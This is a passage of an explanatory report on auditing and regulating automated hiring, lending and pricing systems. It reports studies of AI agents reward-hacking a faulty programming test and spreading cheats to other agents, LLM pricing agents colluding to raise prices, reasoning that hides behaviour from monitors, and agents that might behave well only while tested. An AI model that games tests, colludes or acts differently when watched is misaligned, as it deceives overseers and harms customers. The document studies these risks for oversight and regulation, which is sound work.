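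Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that an auditor can check after every applicant without this problem. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the tool favours one group. The auditor takes applicants in pairs, one white and one Black. Let *w* be 1 if the white applicant passes and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be the same for the Black applicant. After each pair,

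new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(*w* − *b*)),

where λ is the share of the gambler's money at stake. If λ is 0.25, the gambler's $1 becomes $1.25 when only the white applicant passes and $0.75 when only the Black applicant passes. It stays at $1 when both get the same result. The auditor reports a disparity once the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For a 5% chance, that is $20.

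If the tool passes both groups at the same rate, the gambler's average wealth stays at $1 no matter how long the game lasts. The gambler then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the 5% limit covers the whole life of the system, not just a single test. But if the tool passes 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, only the white applicant passes in 33% of pairs and only the Black applicant in 18%. With λ at 0.25, the gambler's wealth typically grows by about 2.2% per pair and reaches $20 after about 140 pairs.

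A fixed stake works badly if the disparity starts late. After 400 pairs from a fair tool that passes 60% of each group, the gambler would typically have about 0.2 cents left and would need about 280 extra pairs to recover. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust λ after each pair, keeping it near zero while the results look fair, increasing it when they point to a disparity, and making it negative if the tool seems to favour the other group.

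They compared this betting method with repeated permutation tests, a common kind of significance test, on credit, census and insurance data. In a few cases the repeated tests detected an unfair model sooner, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. A stricter version, which halved the accepted chance of a false alarm at each new test, usually took longer than betting to detect the unfair model.

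The betting test can miss a disparity that appears briefly and then disappears. It also never clears a system, because a gambler with little money may not have bet for long enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a sequential test that can end with either verdict, although its error rates are not exactly guaranteed. When a system's gap was close to the permitted limit, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching a verdict. This is hard to avoid, because the number of applicants a test needs grows with the inverse square of the gap's distance from the limit. If the law tolerated a gap of 10 percentage points and the true gap was 15, the auditor would need roughly nine times as many applicants as with no tolerance.

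An alarm also doesn't show why the groups' pass rates differ. If the test pools different jobs, a change in who applies for which job can set off the alarm.

### Learning from complaints

Continuous testing needs each applicant's group and result, but a regulator that doesn't have these data, as is often the case, could collect complaints instead. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of complaints with its share of the people who use the system. Suppose Black women make up 10% of applicants and 20% of the people who complain. If the number of complaints per case of harm is at most 1.25 times as high for Black women as for applicants overall, their rate of harm is at least 1.6 times the average (2 / 1.25).

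The regulator can run this comparison as a betting test, updating it with each complaint. Dai and colleagues applied it to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. On March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, the test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 as over-represented by a factor of more than two.

They had no complaint data for a second example, about mortgages, so they simulated complaints from the records of people whom three large lenders had turned down in 2019. They looked for groups that the lenders had often refused despite healthy finances. With a low threshold for over-representation (1.2), the betting test flagged a group after 400 to 640 complaints on average. The lenders had refused financially healthy people in the flagged groups about 1.7 times as often as average. But when the simulation made people with weak finances more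 likely to complain, a faster approximate test with a threshold of 1.6 tended to flag groups that had fared little worse than average.

The main weakness of monitoring complaints is that nobody knows how readily each group complains when harmed. A group that suffers twice the average harm but complains half as readily will file a normal share of complaints. Harm to small groups also takes longer to detect. Many people never complain because they don't know that software rejected them, never saw the job advertisement, or can't tell that a price is above the competitive level.

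Complaints also achieve little if nobody analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) reports no known case in which patterns in the bureau's complaint database led to further enforcement or new legislation, although academics have found worrying trends in the data.

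### Agents that behave well alone

Testing an AI agent in isolation can also give a misleading result. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions prohibited writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

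When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents whose record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

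Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one agent always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but ended at only 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. The effect varied by model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The effect also did not always last, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

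These experiments concern cheating on programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show that a pricing agent would copy a rival's high price. But they do show that how an agent behaves on its own can be a poor guide to how it behaves among others, which is also a reason to test pricing agents against several kinds of rival.

Someone also has to be able to run such a test. A company that owns every agent in a team can inspect the shared record and post warnings, but a seller controls only its own pricing agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

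### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Monitoring can only find harm that has already begun. Other remedies apply to every developer or seller, whether or not anyone has proved harm. For hiring and lending, the leading proposal would require developers to search for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that with some effort a developer can almost always find one, though the least discriminatory model is hard to find.

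Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple way to search. They retrained a model on random samples of its training data, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates from each set of 100, and measured the gap again on new data. On a dataset used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year, the search reduced the gap for all three types of model they tried:

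- For decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points, with no clear loss of accuracy.
- For logistic regression, it fell by 1.7 points, with a small loss of accuracy.
- For random forests, it fell by 1.0 point, and accuracy rose slightly.

On a smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search made no reliable difference. So a search is often worthwhile, but these results don't show that it will always succeed.

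Laufer and colleagues show that when one group is more qualified, reducing the gap in selection rates necessarily reduces accuracy only if the model is already very accurate. In the earlier example, each group has 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified people in one and 300 in the other. A tool that passed every qualified applicant and 200 unqualified applicants from the second group would select 500 people from each. If we score a tool by the share of qualified applicants it passes minus the share of unqualified applicants it passes, this one scores 1 − 200/1,200, or 0.83. The example's original tool, which passed 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants, scores 0.60, so a decision rule with equal selection rates and a score of at least 0.60 must exist. The developer may still be unable to find it, because the available inputs may not identify the right applicants.

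Once a tool's results are known, a plaintiff can always construct a rule that fits the old data perfectly and would have selected both groups equally, but is useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new data. They also warn against punishing a company for rejecting a model that later turns out to be fairer. For random forests, the model their search picked had the smallest gap between groups on new data only 37% of the time.

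The search requires data on race and sex, and retraining a large language model 100 times would be far more expensive than retraining these small ones. The search may also carry legal risk in the United States. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city had discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because of the racial make-up of those who passed. But the Court also said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before giving it, which is a reason to search before release.

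### Telling pricing agents not to collude

Limits on shared data, like those in the RealPage settlement, do little about sellers that use separate programs and public prices. If those programs are language models, the easiest remedy is to tell them not to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports results for two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model given such instructions in the two-firm test market. The table shows averages over 20 runs of 300 rounds.

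| Instructions | Average price | Collusion index (profit) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit; your behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |

The instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price almost to the monopoly level of 1.92 but lowered the sellers' profits. A regulator who looked only at the profit index would think the instruction had worked, even though customers were paying more. The paper suggests that the extra text made this small model worse at choosing prices. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, so the result may not apply to stronger models. Results also varied widely between runs, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

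Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to compare a warning with two stronger measures. The agents received one of two sets of instructions from Fish and colleagues, a cautious set or an exploratory set that encouraged aggressive pricing. The table gives the price version of the collusion index.

| Measure | Cautious instructions | Exploratory instructions |
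|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty for high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Extra seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the cautious instructions, the warning removed more than half of the excess price, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive level. The penalty worked better. In each round, Garra multiplied a firm's accumulated overcharge by a chance of detection that rose with prices, and subtracted the result from the profit the agent saw. The agents didn't know the formula, and their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, but prices still fell close to the competitive level. By the end, the penalty took an average of about 5% of profits.

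Adding a seller had the largest effect, even though the new seller only picked random prices around the old competitive price of 1.47. Both agents then charged less than the new competitive price of about 1.38. Garra ran only seven simulations for each combination, so the ranking of the three measures is tentative.

The stronger measures would also be harder to use. To calculate the penalty, a regulator has to know the competitive price, and therefore the sellers' costs. In most places, it would also need a new law to fine firms for high prices without proof of an agreement. An extra seller needs real products to sell, and someone has to pay for its losses. If it pushes prices below the competitive level for long, it could drive other sellers out.

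### Wrappers that limit regret

A regulator could instead require sellers to change how their pricing programs work. Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal by Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner for a "pricing wrapper", a second program that a seller attaches to its own so that the two together have low regret. A seller could keep its own software but would break the rule by running it without the wrapper.

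A simple wrapper might add up the profit the seller has missed, which is its regret. If both sellers in the test market charge 1.70, each has a regret of about 0.017 a round, so a wrapper with a total limit of 1.0 will lower the price after about 60 rounds. A rival with its own wrapper will then have regret at 1.70 too, so its price will also fall. Each cut makes a further small cut profitable until both prices are close to the competitive level. Nobody has to prove an agreement or show that the programs punish price cuts.

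Like the regret test, the wrapper has to use calibrated regret, because a rival can exploit the weaker version. A seller could also defeat the wrapper by entering a false cost. The wrapper may need to try some unprofitable prices, which would cost honest sellers money. A legal objection is that the rule would require a firm to undercut its rivals whenever that is profitable in the short run, a duty that competition law doesn't impose on human managers.

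### Certifying market agents before use

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* proposes that reasoning agents be required to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions in real markets. It argues that neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's reasoning is reliable evidence of collusion. In a test of the reasoning, the DeepSeek model's internal numerical values were changed while it was choosing prices. The profit index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the direction of the change. Seven language models then rated how collusive the agents' written reasoning was, and none of their ratings tracked the change in behaviour.

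This shows that an agent's pricing can change a great deal without a visible change in its reasoning, at least when someone alters its internal values. It is weaker evidence about unaltered agents. When the researchers instead told the agents to collude, their reasoning did become more collusive.

The proposed certificate would depend on an agent's prices and profits in simulated markets. To pass, an agent would have to charge close to the competitive price, so one that charged 1.90 would fail even if it earned little. Each agent would face copies of itself and rivals known to compete or collude. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train for them. A seller that changed the approved instructions or retrained the model would lose the certificate.

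That last condition would make certification expensive, because sellers revise their instructions and developers replace their models often, and each change would require a new test. A certificate that covered many products would cost less, but it would be weaker evidence about any one market. Simulations also leave out much of what affects real prices, such as uncertain demand and different costs. The paper argues that real markets may still make collusion easier because they have regular seasons and familiar competitors, but it doesn't test this. Its proposal to assume that reasoning agents collude until they pass a test also goes further than the evidence supports, since Tran and Yu found retaliation in only one of nine prompted models.

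Some critics object that the law would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully match a rival's high price. The paper answers that the law tolerates such matching partly because people find it hard to sustain without talking to each other, while AI agents may not. This is a reasonable argument for treating agents differently if they prove better than people at sustaining high prices in real markets, but nobody has yet shown that language models are.

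An agent might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only during official tests. The paper suggests examining the model's internal values for signs that it has recognised a test. A regulator could also compare the agent's prices after release with those it charged in the test, although changes in costs or demand could also explain a difference.
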